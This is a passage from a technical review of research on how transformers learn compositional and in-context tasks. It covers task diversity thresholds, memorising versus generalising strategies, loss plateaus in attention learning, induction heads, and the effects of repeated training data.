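$$n^{2.5-0.5/k}.$$

The measured exponent was 2.26, close to the 2.25 that the formula gives for $k=2$. It was stable across GPT-2 models with 68 million to 1.5 billion weights.

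On questions outside the covered set, accuracy stayed at chance however long training lasted. These questions depended on random table entries that never occurred in training, so no method could have inferred them. The result therefore does not show that connection is necessary. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) relates its measure of how well training tasks cover their components to "connected support", which earlier work had named as a condition for generalising to new combinations. The measure is continuous, so it can also capture degrees of partial coverage.

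*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) provides the most direct test of cause and effect. Its networks are linear and give each entity a position and each relation a fixed displacement, much like the step between counterparts in the analogy task. They first learned two separate groups of entities that used the same relations, and answered at most about one of 80 questions across the two groups correctly. Rydel then continued training two copies of each network on the same data, except that one copy also received a single fact linking the groups. The copies with this fact came to answer 78 to 80 questions correctly on average, and the copies without it fewer than one.

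In this setting the link was necessary because without it the training facts did not determine the position of one group relative to the other. Even with the link, the networks still took a median of 2,250 to 24,082 further passes through the data, depending on their depth, to answer 72 of the 80 questions. In most runs they also temporarily lost at least one fact they had already learned. The result depends heavily on the fixed displacements, which make every relation behave the same way in both groups. A transformer would have to learn that regularity from its data, and Rydel did not test whether the theory extends to nonlinear networks.

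## More kinds of task in the training data

In the experiments so far, one set of rules usually applied throughout training. Researchers can also give each training sequence its own hidden rule, which the network must infer from examples in the sequence. For example, after "2 gives 6, 5 gives 15, 4 gives", it should predict 12. Language models do something similar when a prompt contains a few worked examples. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model learns the rule from its input while its weights stay the same.

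Task diversity can mean the number of rules of one kind, such as lines with different slopes, or the number of kinds, such as lines, parabolas and logical functions. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, point out that the literature uses the term for both. The two have been linked to different effects. The number of rules of one kind can determine whether the network ends up with a strategy that works for new rules, while adding more kinds can make the first progress come sooner.

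### Recognising a line or fitting a new one

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on the simplest version of this problem. Each sequence contains up to 16 pairs of an input $x$, which is eight random numbers, and an output $y=w^\top x+\text{noise}$. The eight hidden weights in $w$ are fixed within a sequence. Before training, the researchers drew $M$ weight vectors, or tasks, at random, and every training sequence used one of them. The inputs and noise were always new, so the network could memorise the $M$ tasks but not the answers.

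It could then predict the next output in two ways. One is to compare the examples with each of the $M$ training tasks and average those tasks, giving more weight to the ones that fit:

$$\hat w_{\text{match}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w_i^\top x_j)^2\Big).$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, which was 0.25. The other is ridge regression, which ignores the training tasks and fits the examples afresh:

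$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y,$$

where $X$ contains the inputs seen so far and $y$ their outputs. The term σ²$I$ pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few examples.

Suppose that $x$ is a single number and that training included only two lines, with slopes 1 and 3. A new line has slope 2.4, and its first example, without noise, is $x=1$, $y=2.4$. Matching gives a slope of 2.92, because the line with slope 3 fits much better. Ridge regression gives 2.4/1.25 = 1.92. After 16 such examples, matching has converged to 3.00, while ridge regression has reached 2.36 and is still approaching 2.4.

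On the training tasks, however, no method has a lower loss than matching, so a network that uses ridge regression does slightly worse than it could on its training objective.

### How many tasks are enough?

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer for 500,000 steps on different numbers of tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, it behaved like the matching strategy and did poorly on new tasks. As the number of tasks rose further, its predictions moved smoothly towards those of ridge regression, and with enough tasks it did about as well as ridge regression on new ones.

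The evidence for a threshold comes from giving the network more sequences per task. Extra sequences made its predictions less like ridge regression when there were between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, but more like it when there were 32,768 or more. Larger batches and longer training gave the same turning point. Raventós and colleagues infer that with unlimited data per task, the smooth change would become a jump somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. They extrapolated this jump rather than observing it, and it would occur as the number of tasks increases, not as training proceeds.

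The network did better than a blurred version of the matching strategy, which replaces each training task with a cloud of similar ones, even with the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. This suggests that the network's performance can't be explained just by its having too many tasks to store precisely.

The threshold also depends on the network and the problem. A smaller network, with four layers and narrower internal states, needed fewer tasks to generalise, with a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096. The threshold rose roughly in proportion to the number of inputs, from about 16,000 tasks for 8 inputs to about 65,000 for 32. This increase is modest compared with that in the number of tasks needed to cover all possible directions of $w$, which grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Weight decay lowered the threshold, as one might expect from its effect in modular arithmetic,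 but it also made the predictions worse.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found the same pair of strategies in regression, urn and classification tasks.

In the urn task, each urn contains its own mixture of coloured balls, and the network predicts the next ball from those drawn so far. With a memorising strategy, it works out which of the training urns the balls probably came from. With a generalising strategy, it counts the balls of each colour and adds one to each count, to allow for colours that haven't come up yet. If there are eight colours and four of the first ten balls are red, the generalising strategy gives red a probability of 5/18, or 28 per cent. In the classification task, the network labels a noisy copy of an item that appeared earlier in the sequence. It can recall the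 label from training or read it from the sequence.

In all three settings, networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising strategy and those trained on many behaved like the generalising one. At intermediate numbers of tasks, the network was closer to the generalising strategy early in training but later became closer to the memorising one. Researchers call this transient generalisation.

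Wurgaft and colleagues explain both patterns with one formula. They treat the network's output as a weighted average of the two strategies and calculate the weights as if training were weighing evidence for each. After $N$ steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

ΔL is how much lower the average loss on the training tasks is with the memorising strategy than with the other strategy. $K$ is the complexity of a strategy, which the researchers estimated by compressing the code and data needed to carry it out. The memorising strategy has to include a list of all the training tasks, so its complexity grows with their number. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the networks' predictions. The two strategies have equal weight when η is 0, and memorising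 has 88 per cent of the weight when η is 2.

The formula rests on two assumptions: that networks initially favour simple strategies, and that evidence from the loss accumulates more slowly than in proportion to the number of steps. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the generalising strategy wins. The memorising strategy fits the training tasks better, though, and this advantage keeps adding up until it outweighs the extra complexity. Setting η to zero gives the step at which that happens:

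$$N^*=\left[\frac{\log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

Training on more tasks delays this changeover for two reasons. The list to memorise gets longer, and ΔL shrinks because a longer list more closely resembles the full range of possible tasks. If α = 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity penalty and halving ΔL makes the quantity in brackets four times as large, so the changeover takes 16 times as long to arrive. A network trained on many tasks may therefore still be generalising when training stops.

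Across 72 sets of runs with different network widths, sequence lengths and numbers of dimensions, the formula explained an average of 97 per cent of the variance in the regression networks' predictions. For classification the mean agreement was 92 per cent, and for urns the mean rank correlation was 0.97. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the constants on some combinations of training length and task diversity, and the formula also predicted the networks' behaviour on others. But it describes only the choice between two strategies that the researchers had already identified, and only on sequences from the training tasks. They also acknowledge that compressed file size is a crude guide to how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement.

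Wider networks shifted towards memorising, and the fitted value of β fell as width increased. This agrees with the lower threshold that Raventós and colleagues found in a small network. In both studies, extra capacity made it harder to learn a strategy that works for new tasks.

### Why generalisation can come first and then fade

In modular arithmetic, networks usually memorise first and generalise later. Networks that learn in context can do the reverse, because memorising the training tasks fits the training data better than the general method does. In modular arithmetic, memorised answers and the trigonometric method both solve every training equation, so weight decay can favour whichever needs smaller weights. In regression from a few noisy examples, a network that knows the $M$ possible tasks can always achieve a lower training loss than one that does not. A preference for simplicity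 can delay its use of that knowledge, but with enough training the network may come to use it because doing so lowers the loss.

Raventós and colleagues had already seen the general strategy fade in their small network. With up to 1,024 tasks, the network's predictions first approached ridge regression and then moved away. The turning point came at a training step proportional to about $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so it took roughly twice as many steps to reach with four times as many tasks. With more than 1,024 tasks, the network was still approaching ridge regression after 2 million steps. They took this difference as further evidence of a real threshold.

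Wurgaft and colleagues disagree, because in their urn experiments even networks trained on many tasks slowly drifted towards memorising. If this holds generally, the number of tasks needed to prevent memorising grows with the length of training, much as the minimum weight decay needed depends on the length of the run. Their formula does allow generalisation to persist indefinitely in practice, when there are so many tasks that the two strategies give nearly the same predictions and ΔL is close to zero.

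The learning-rate schedule makes the disagreement hard to settle. Both groups lowered the learning rate late in training in the relevant experiments, and Wurgaft and colleagues found that their latest changeovers did not fit the formula because the drift towards memorising had slowed. A network that seems to have settled on ridge regression may have stopped changing because its updates had become small.

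The loss of generalisation is not necessarily abrupt either. The formula predicts that the balance between the strategies changes fastest when they are nearly equal, and the urn networks matched this prediction. But the change follows an S-shaped curve in $N^{1-\alpha}$, so its later part is stretched out when plotted against the number of steps.

### Several families of task at once

The number of steps before a network makes any progress is a separate matter. In *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences of 120 input–output pairs, with ten numbers in each input. For the regression tasks, they drew a new function for every sequence, so the networks had no fixed list of functions to memorise. The networks still went through a long loss plateau before they began to use the examples.

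The researchers combined up to six families of functions. Besides linear and quadratic functions, they used sparse linear functions, in which only three of the ten inputs matter, and "leaky" linear functions, which halve any negative output. The last two families were parities, where every input is +1 or −1 and the output is the product of two or three inputs that the network has to identify. The table gives the average step at which training left the plateau.

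| Families trained together | Linear | Quadratic | Sparse linear | Leaky linear | Parity of 2 | Parity of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | 33,800 | 9,700 | over 1,000,000 | over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 17,500 | 3,700 | 26,500 | 60,300 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 5,300 | 2,300 | 6,600 | 9,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 2,300 | 3,200 |

Linear regression left its plateau 19 times sooner when trained with all six task families than when trained alone. The total batch size was the same, so only a sixth of the sequences were linear, and the network needed over a hundred times fewer linear examples to leave the plateau. Neither parity task left the plateau within a million steps when trained alone, but each did so after a few thousand steps in the full mixture. Training finished quickly after the plateau, and with six families, linear regression was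 essentially complete by step 2,400.

The network learned even the leaky linear functions five times faster in the mixture, although they were the quickest to learn alone. The speed-up therefore can't come only from easy families preparing the network for harder ones, as two-hop questions prepared networks for four-hop ones.

Kim and colleagues also found that, during the plateau, the network uses the examples to identify which family a sequence belongs to, then gives the best answer possible without identifying the particular function. For a parity of two inputs, this is slightly better than chance. If eight of the ten inputs are +1 and two are −1, then 29 of the 45 possible pairs have a product of +1, so +1 is the better guess. Averaged over all inputs, such guesses are right about 55 per cent of the time, which matches the network's accuracy on the plateau.

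They propose that the families share a component that is hard to learn, and that training on several families together makes it easier to find. To test this, they trained a network on one family until it left the plateau, then switched it to another. Its second plateau was shorter than that of a network starting from random weights. This supports the idea of a shared component but does not show what that component is.

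One candidate for the shared component was the induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Kim and colleagues trained networks on a retrieval task that requires this, then switched them to the function families. This did not shorten the plateaus much, so the shared component must involve something else.

The benefit of adding tasks can go in one direction only. When the researchers added a task based on randomly generated automata (simple machines that produce strings of symbols), the plateaus of the other families became shorter, but the plateau of the automaton task did not. The effect does not depend on attention, since they also found shorter plateaus in Mamba and Hyena, two kinds of sequence model that work without it.

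### What two tasks share

In June 2026, Kwon and colleagues studied a case where the benefit of a shared component can be calculated. Their network has a single attention layer without the usual non-linear step, and its tasks are again linear functions. Each family of tasks uses only certain directions of the input. If the first family uses features 1 and 2, and the second uses features 2 and 3, then feature 2 accounts for half of the training signal, and features 1 and 3 for a quarter each. For comparison, they trained a network on a single family that uses all three features equally.

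The network learns a strength $\lambda_i$ for each direction and a factor $v$ that all directions share. In the limit of long sequences, each strength grows at a rate proportional to

$$\sigma_i\,(1-v\lambda_i^2)\,v\lambda_i,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the direction's share of the signal. At the start, $v$ and every $\lambda_i$ are tiny, so their product is smaller still and almost nothing happens. This is the plateau. The shared direction has the largest $\sigma_i$ and grows first, raising $v$ with it. With $v$ no longer tiny, the other directions grow quickly. When all the directions have equal shares, none of them gets this help from a faster one.

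For very small starting weights, the approximate ratio of the growth time with two families to the growth time with one is

$$\rho=\frac{1+\kappa}{1+\sqrt{\kappa}},$$

where κ is the shared directions' part of the total signal. In the three-feature example κ is 0.5, and the growth time is 12 per cent shorter. The largest reduction is about 17 per cent, when κ is about 0.17. If the families share nothing, or everything, there is no gain.

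This confirms the explanation of Kim and colleagues within a simple model, but the size of the effect is very different from the 95 per cent by which six families had shortened the plateau of linear regression. Part of the difference may come from the study design, because Kwon and colleagues calculated the gain for only two families and compared it with one family that covers the same directions. The model shows that a shared component can shorten a plateau, but not that it accounts for most of the reduction in ordinary transformers.

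Kwon and colleagues also proved that, after training, their network can handle any task built from directions that occur in at least one family. In the example, it could learn a function of features 1 and 3 from its context, even though no training task combined them. It would fail on a function of feature 4, and its error grows with the angle between the new task and the directions it was trained on. The proof holds even when the families have no direction in common. Such families extend the range of tasks the network can handle, although they do not shorten its plateau.

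*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* measures diversity by how much of a sphere the training tasks cover. As coverage grows, transformers switch from a solution that works only within the covered region to one that also works outside that region. So even with an unlimited number of tasks, a network trained on a narrow range can learn a specialised strategy.

### Easier sums through other operations

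Joint training can also let a smaller network learn a task. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (2025) looked for the smallest transformers that could learn each operation, or mixture of operations, in ListOps, a set of nested calculations on lists of numbers. Sums are taken modulo 10, so in MAX(3, SUM(7, 8), 2) the inner sum is 5, and the final answer is also 5.

Modular sums were the hardest operation to learn alone. When the training data also contained maximums and medians, smaller networks could learn the sums. Combining two hard operations did not help, and neither did joint training when the modulus was prime.

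The proposed explanation is that the network learns properties of numbers from the other operations. To find a maximum or a median, it has to represent their order, such as 3 lying between 2 and 4. Networks trained on sums alone showed little sign of this order in their embeddings and may have been memorising the addition table. The embeddings of jointly trained networks reflected the order and clearly separated even numbers from odd ones.

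The separation of even and odd may also help explain the exception for prime moduli. Modulo 10, an odd number plus an even number is always odd, so a network can get part of the answer right before it has learned the rest. This rule fails modulo 7, where 5 + 4 leaves a remainder of 2. More generally, arithmetic modulo a composite number contains a simpler arithmetic modulo each of its factors, while a prime modulus has no such intermediate step.

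In a further experiment, the researchers took networks too small to learn sums when trained on sums alone, and first trained them on maximums and medians. These networks could then learn pure sums, so they were large enough to hold a solution that training from random weights had failed to find. The smallest sufficient size therefore depends on the training data and procedure as well as the task. This supports Wei and colleagues' warning that better data might lower the scale at which an ability emerges.

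Extra tasks can help for a simpler reason, by supplying material that the target task lacks. *Why is A+B Better Than B?*, by Nguyen, Huang and colleagues, models two tasks as finding routes through the same graph. When neither task covers a whole target route but the two together do, joint training preserves accuracy along it. Training on one task alone carries a penalty that grows exponentially with the length of the missing stretch. This cannot explain the gain on pure sums, because examples of maximums and medians contain no sums.

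## Finding the relevant token: why the loss stalls and then drops

A network that continues a pattern from examples has to both find the useful tokens in its input and do the calculation. In several tasks with long loss plateaus, learning to find the tokens takes most of the training time. Nearly all the experiments on this draw fresh examples at every step, so the network has no memorised answers to replace.

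### What a stalled network has already learned

Gopalani and Hu mainly studied a moving-window sum. The network reads 16 numbers, copies the first, then outputs the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. If the list begins 3, 5, 14, the outputs begin 3, 8, 2. The network has one layer and one linear attention head. Linear attention omits softmax, the step that usually makes attention weights positive and sum to 1. The loss still stalled without softmax, which earlier researchers had blamed for plateaus, but the stall was shorter.

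The network finds a partial solution before the loss stalls. It soon copies the first number correctly, which requires no addition. On other tasks, it learns whether the sum of two four-digit numbers has a fifth digit, or produces the right symbols in the wrong order when rearranging a list.

For the rest of the moving-window sum, the network mostly repeated itself. Within about 50 training steps, some 80 per cent of its outputs matched the next one, and the internal states it used to compute them had become almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Neither was true before training began. The states were distinct just before the attention layer and alike just after it, probably because every position drew on much the same mixture of tokens. Repetition is also very easy to learn. When Gopalani and Hu trained a network to output the first number 16 times, the loss had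 no plateau.

They also measured the share of attention on the correct positions, which for each sum are the two numbers to be added. This share rose from near 0 to about 0.8 over the run, and it was already rising while the loss hardly moved. Like the progress measures of Nanda and colleagues for modular addition, it shows gradual change underlying a sudden improvement. But it doesn't require reverse-engineering a trained network first, because the correct positions can be worked out from the task.

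### Changing the attention pattern during training

An early rise in correct attention might accompany the end of the plateau without causing it. To test this, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. Multiplying it by 10 from the start made the network learn sooner, and its internal states never became as similar as in unmodified training. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged both the plateau and the repetition.

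In another test, they froze parts of a fully trained network and retrained the rest from random weights. When they froze the embeddings and the weights that determine the attention pattern, the network learned quickly and without a significant plateau. The plateau remained when they froze only the feed-forward layer, or only the embeddings and output layer. So the network can learn the addition quickly once it attends to the right numbers.

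Baherwani and colleagues found the same bottleneck on two other tasks. In one, the input is a row of 16 bits, and each output bit depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. The loss fell in a series of drops, one each time the network found the inputs for another output bit. The order in which it learned the output bits varied with the seed. When the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct inputs, the network learned the whole task almost at once.

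The difficulty of learning an output also depends on how many input bits determine it. With 16 input bits, the hardest outputs to learn were those that depended on about half of them. With 32, the network learned almost nothing within 10,000 steps unless each output depended on a single bit or on all of them. This fits the idea that the network searches for the relevant bits, because there are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 but 12,870 ways to choose eight.

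The other task uses a row of coloured cells that changes step by step. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so the network always needs to look at three cells in the previous row. But longer rows produced much longer plateaus, and with 512 cells the network made no progress in 10,000 training steps. With a bonus for attending to the right cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps whatever the length of the row. The number of colours and the number of possible rules did not affect the plateau's length.

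### Why attention has nothing to learn from at first

These interventions give the network part of the answer. They show that the search is slow but don't explain why. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, proved one reason for the slowness in a very simple task, where a one-layer network must decide whether a string contains a particular symbol.

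The network has an attention weight for each symbol and an output weight that sets how strongly that symbol counts towards a "yes". Its answer depends on the average of the output weights of the symbols in the string, weighted by attention. If all the output weights are equal, moving attention from one symbol to another doesn't change the answer, so the gradient for the attention weights is zero. Attention can start to learn only when the output weights have begun to distinguish the target symbol from the rest.

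Han and Ghoshdastidar tested this by training the two sets of weights separately, in different orders. The table shows results averaged over 50 seeds for a task with 50 symbols and for a regression task in which only one vector in the input determines the answer.

| What they trained, in order | Accuracy in finding the symbol | Test loss in regression |
|---|---|---|
| Both together | 100% | 0.01 |
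| Attention only | 50% | 0.50 |
| Output only | 86% | 0.48 |
| Attention for one step, then output | 76% | 0.43 |
| Output for one step, attention for one step, then output | 100% | 0.01 |

A single step on the attention weights was enough, as long as a step on the output weights came first. If attention starts out evenly spread, the reverse order provably fails for at least one possible target symbol, however large the attention step is.

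The training order mattered less when the network had to detect two symbols at once and had four attention heads. In that setting, training only the attention reached 94 per cent accuracy, about the same as the three-stage order, and training everything together reached 99 per cent. When several heads start with random weights, some may favour a target symbol from the outset, which gives their attention something to learn from. The proof therefore applies best to small networks with few heads.

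### How long the plateau lasts

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, turned this mutual dependence into a formula. Their input is a sequence of $T$ random vectors with $d$ numbers each. Only the last vector, $x_T$, matters, and the correct answer is $W^*x_T$ for a fixed matrix $W^*$. The simplified network computes

$$y=W\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t x_t,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention on position $t$. It has to learn both the matrix $W$ and the attention scores from which softmax computes the $\alpha_t$. At the start, $W$ is zero and every position receives the same attention, $1/T$.

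Two numbers are enough to follow the training. One is $w$, which measures how far $W$ has moved towards $W^*$. It starts at 0 and would be $\sqrt d$ in a perfect solution. The other is $\Delta a$, the lead of the relevant token's attention score over the scores of the other tokens. Suppose that the relevant token occurs $B$ times in the sequence, and let α be the attention on each copy. The loss is then

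$$L=\frac{(\sqrt d-B\alpha w)^2}{2d}+\frac{(1-B\alpha)^2w^2}{2d(T-B)}.$$

The first term is the error in the contribution of the relevant token, and the second is the noise that the other tokens add. For long sequences and large $d$, gradient descent on this loss begins approximately as

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\lambda(1+\Delta a),\qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt}=\lambda w,\qquad \lambda=\frac{B}{\sqrt d\,T}.$$

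Because $w$ is 0 at the start, $\Delta a$ doesn't change at first. Meanwhile $w$ grows very slowly, because the relevant token makes up only a small part of the mixture that reaches $W$. As $w$ grows, attention begins to shift towards the relevant token, which makes $w$ grow faster, and so on. With these starting values, the solution is

$$w=\sinh(\lambda t),\qquad \Delta a=\cosh(\lambda t)-1.$$

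Near the start, the loss is approximately $\tfrac12-\lambda w(1+\Delta a)$. Inserting the solution gives

$$L\approx\tfrac12\big(1-\lambda\sinh(2\lambda t)\big).$$

The loss has fallen by a share ε of its initial value when $\lambda\sinh(2\lambda t)=\varepsilon$. For large $x$, the inverse of sinh is close to $\ln(2x)$, so this happens at

$$t\approx\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{2B}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T}{B}\right).$$

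Suppose $T=256$, $d=64$ and ε = 0.8, so the plateau ends when the loss has dropped by 80 per cent, and $\sqrt d\,T$ is 2,048. With one copy of the relevant token, the formula gives 1,024 × ln 3,277, or about 8,300 time units. With four copies, it gives 256 × ln 819, or about 1,700. One time unit corresponds to one step at a learning rate of 1.

The formula gets the dependence on $T$ and $d$ roughly right but overestimates the wait. The law that Zucchet and colleagues fitted to simulations of the simplified network,

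$$1.51\,T^{0.99}B^{-0.99}d^{0.49},$$

gives about 2,800 and 700 time units for the same two cases. The formula treats attention as growing in proportion to $1+\Delta a$, which holds only near the start. Until it comes close to its limit, attention really grows in proportion to $e^{\Delta a}$. With this correction the equations become $dw/dt=\lambda e^{\Delta a}$ and $d\Delta a/dt=\lambda we^{\Delta a}$. Dividing the second by the first gives $\Delta a=w^2/2$, and the time until attention takes off is

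$$\frac1\lambda\int_0^\infty e^{-w^2/2}\,dw=\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\,\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{B}\approx1.25\,\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{B}.$$

This is about 2,600 time units for one copy, close to the value in the simulations. The logarithm has disappeared, which explains why a simple power law fits so well.

The effect of $B$ depends on the assumption, made in the equation for $\Delta a$, that all copies of the relevant token share one attention score. If each position had its own separately trained score, each copy would receive only its own part of the gradient, and four copies would halve the plateau instead of quartering it. A transformer computes every token's score with the same weights, so what it learns about one copy partly carries over to the others.

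According to the equations, if attention were correct from the start, the loss would fall immediately and reach the threshold after about 50 time units. If $W$ were correct instead, attention would still take nearly 300. A correct $W$ would therefore shorten the time considerably from 2,600, whereas a correct feed-forward layer hardly helped in Gopalani and Hu's frozen-network experiment. This may be because their feed-forward layer was trained to use the internal states of a finished network, which a new network doesn't produce until its other parts have been trained.

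### From the simplified network to transformers

Zucchet and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on a harder version of the task. The relevant vector appeared at a random position, and an extra number in each vector marked whether it was relevant. The loss still stalled and then dropped, but the length of the plateau depended differently on $T$ and $d$. For a network with two layers and four heads, trained with Adam, they fitted

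$$0.76\,d^{1.29}\,T^{0.80}\,B^{-0.80}$$

training steps. The table shows what this law and three others imply for harder versions of the task.

| Network | Twice as many tokens | Twice as many dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified network | 2.0 times as long | 1.4 times as long |
| Transformer, two layers, Adam | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Transformer, one layer, Adam | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Transformer, one layer, SGD | 2.1 times | 2.7 times |

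The theory therefore predicts the direction of each effect in transformers, but not its size. The fit also can't isolate the effect of repetition on the plateau, because it includes $T$ and $B$ only as the ratio $T/B$.

The position of the relevant token considerably affects how long the plateau lasts. When that token was always at the same position, the network could rely on position alone, and doubling the number of tokens lengthened the plateau by only about 22 per cent.

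More attention heads could speed up the search, since each head can try a different pattern. They did help in Baherwani and colleagues' tasks, and a network with 128 very small heads still learned the task with 16 output bits quickly. Zucchet and colleagues found slightly longer plateaus with more heads, but they didn't adjust the learning rate for each size. Their task also has only one pattern to find, so extra heads are less useful.

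MLP-Mixer, an architecture that combines positions with a fixed learned matrix instead of attention, learned the 16-bit task about ten times faster than a transformer. It did worse on the coloured cells, probably because it had to learn the same local pattern separately for every position.

### Associative recall and the induction head

In the regression task, the researchers designed the data so that only one token matters. In associative recall, the relevant token depends on the question. The input is a list of pairs followed by a query, such as

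Y I, A X, U R, Z Y, C A, Z.

The query is Z, and the correct answer is Y, because Y followed Z earlier in the sequence. The pairs change from one sequence to the next, so the network can't store the answers in its weights.

Transformers usually solve this with an induction head, which needs two attention layers. In the first layer, each position attends to the token just before it and adds that token's identity to its own state. In the example, the state at Y now records that Z came before it. In the second layer, the final Z attends to the position that follows an earlier Z, and the head copies the token there, Y, to the output.

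The second layer can't search for labels until the first has written them, and writing labels has little benefit until the second layer uses them. In Zucchet and colleagues' four-layer transformers, the third layer learned to write the labels and the fourth learned to find them. Both attention patterns formed at the same time, and accuracy rose in a single jump.

Zucchet and colleagues defined the onset as the step at which accuracy reached 5 per cent, and found that it was proportional to

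$$N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79}\,N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25},$$

where $N_{\text{tokens}}$ is the number of different symbols and $N_{\text{pairs}}$ the number of pairs in the sequence. Doubling the number of symbols multiplies the delay by 1.7, but doubling the number of pairs multiplies it by about 4.8. They suggest that the effect is so strong because a longer list makes both patterns harder to find, and each adds to the exponent. They did not test this separately.

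### Several patterns, one after another

The two parts of an induction head form together because neither is useful without the other. A network can learn attention patterns one at a time when each is useful on its own. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) uses generated sequences in which each token depends on three groups of earlier positions that differ in how strongly they influence it.

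After 60 steps, all three heads of a one-layer network attended mainly to the most influential group, although each head could have taken a different group from the start. By step 300, one head had moved to the next group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own. When all the groups had equal influence, the network learned one of them first, then the other two together. If the heads began with exactly the same attention weights, they never diverged, and the network learned only the most influential group.

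The number of stages also depended on the amount of training data. With small training sets, the network stopped after one or two groups. A model can therefore appear to lack an ability because it had too little training data to reach that stage.

### Repetition within a context

A relevant token is easier to find when it occurs several times. In associative recall, Zucchet and colleagues found that repeating the queried pair within training sequences made the onset come up to about four times sooner, as measured on sequences without repetition.

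Too much repetition has the opposite effect on such tests. When the queried pair occurs at least twice and every other pair occurs once, the network can ignore the query and answer with the most common value. This works on the repetitive training sequences but fails on the others. Repetition always sped up learning on the training sequences. In some heavily repetitive runs, accuracy on ordinary sequences began to rise late in training, as in grokking, perhaps because the training data still included a few ordinary sequences.

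Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, had already found that repetition affects which strategy a network learns. Their network saw eight handwritten characters with labels and had to label a ninth. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the labels or look for a matching character in the sequence. In "bursty" sequences, the same kind of character as the ninth appeared three times among the eight examples. To test whether the network used the examples, the researchers gave it new characters with arbitrary labels.

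The larger the share of bursty sequences, the better the network did on new characters and the worse it remembered the labels of familiar ones. Increasing the number of kinds of character from 100 to 1,600 had a similar effect, because each kind then appeared less often and was harder to memorise. In some runs, the network relied first on the examples and later on memory, much like the regression networks that lost their general strategy when trained on few tasks.

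When some characters were much more common than others, a network could both memorise the common ones and use the examples for the rest. This worked best when a character's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank, so that the tenth most common character appeared a tenth as often as the most common. Word frequencies in many languages follow roughly this pattern. Recurrent networks of the same size, which have no attention, did not learn to use the examples when trained on the same data.

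Zucchet and colleagues suggest that burstiness has its effect because repetition makes the induction head form sooner. The network can then use the examples before it has memorised the labels.

### Repetition across examples

Seeing the same item in many different training sequences can also shorten a plateau. In Zucchet and colleagues' regression task, suppose that the relevant vector is the same special vector in a share $p$ of the sequences and random in the rest. The predicted length of the plateau is then proportional to

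$$\frac{\sqrt d\,T}{\sqrt{p^2d+(1-p)^2}}.$$

With 64 dimensions and $p=0.5$, the plateau is about a quarter as long as without repetition. The network quickly learns to handle the special vector, which is enough to direct its attention to the right position. It can then learn from the random vectors there too. The advantage is temporary because the network trains on fewer random vectors and takes longer to finish learning them. In associative recall, using two symbols as the query more often than the others made the onset come up to about twice as early.

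Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, found a much larger effect from repeating whole examples. They trained transformers with 35 million weights to multiply two numbers up to a million and give the result modulo 67. Every run used 600 million training examples in total, but the number of distinct ones varied.

| Distinct examples | Average accuracy | Runs that reached 99% |
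|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.4% | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 40.4% | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 59.5% | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 5.4% | 0 of 30 |
| Unlimited | 3.0% | 0 of 30 |

In the successful runs, accuracy rose in sudden steps separated by long flat stretches. Some of the networks with 100 million distinct examples just needed more training. When Charton and Kempe extended training to 2 billion examples, 5 of 19 such networks succeeded, but still none of those with unlimited data did.

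Fresh data did work when the researchers mixed in a small repeated set. They drew a quarter of the training data from 2.5 million randomly chosen examples, so each of these appeared about 60 times, and the rest of the data was new. Of 26 networks trained this way, 58 per cent reached 99 per cent accuracy. Choosing especially easy or informative examples for the repeated set brought little or no benefit on a related task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

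Attention can't be the whole explanation for this effect, because repetition also helps networks without attention. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained such networks to decide whether the number of ones among six particular bits out of 20 was odd or even. They used the whole dataset at every step. The network learned the task in 1,500 steps with 16,384 examples, but needed more than 2,000 steps and about a hundred times as much computation with all 1,048,576 possible inputs.

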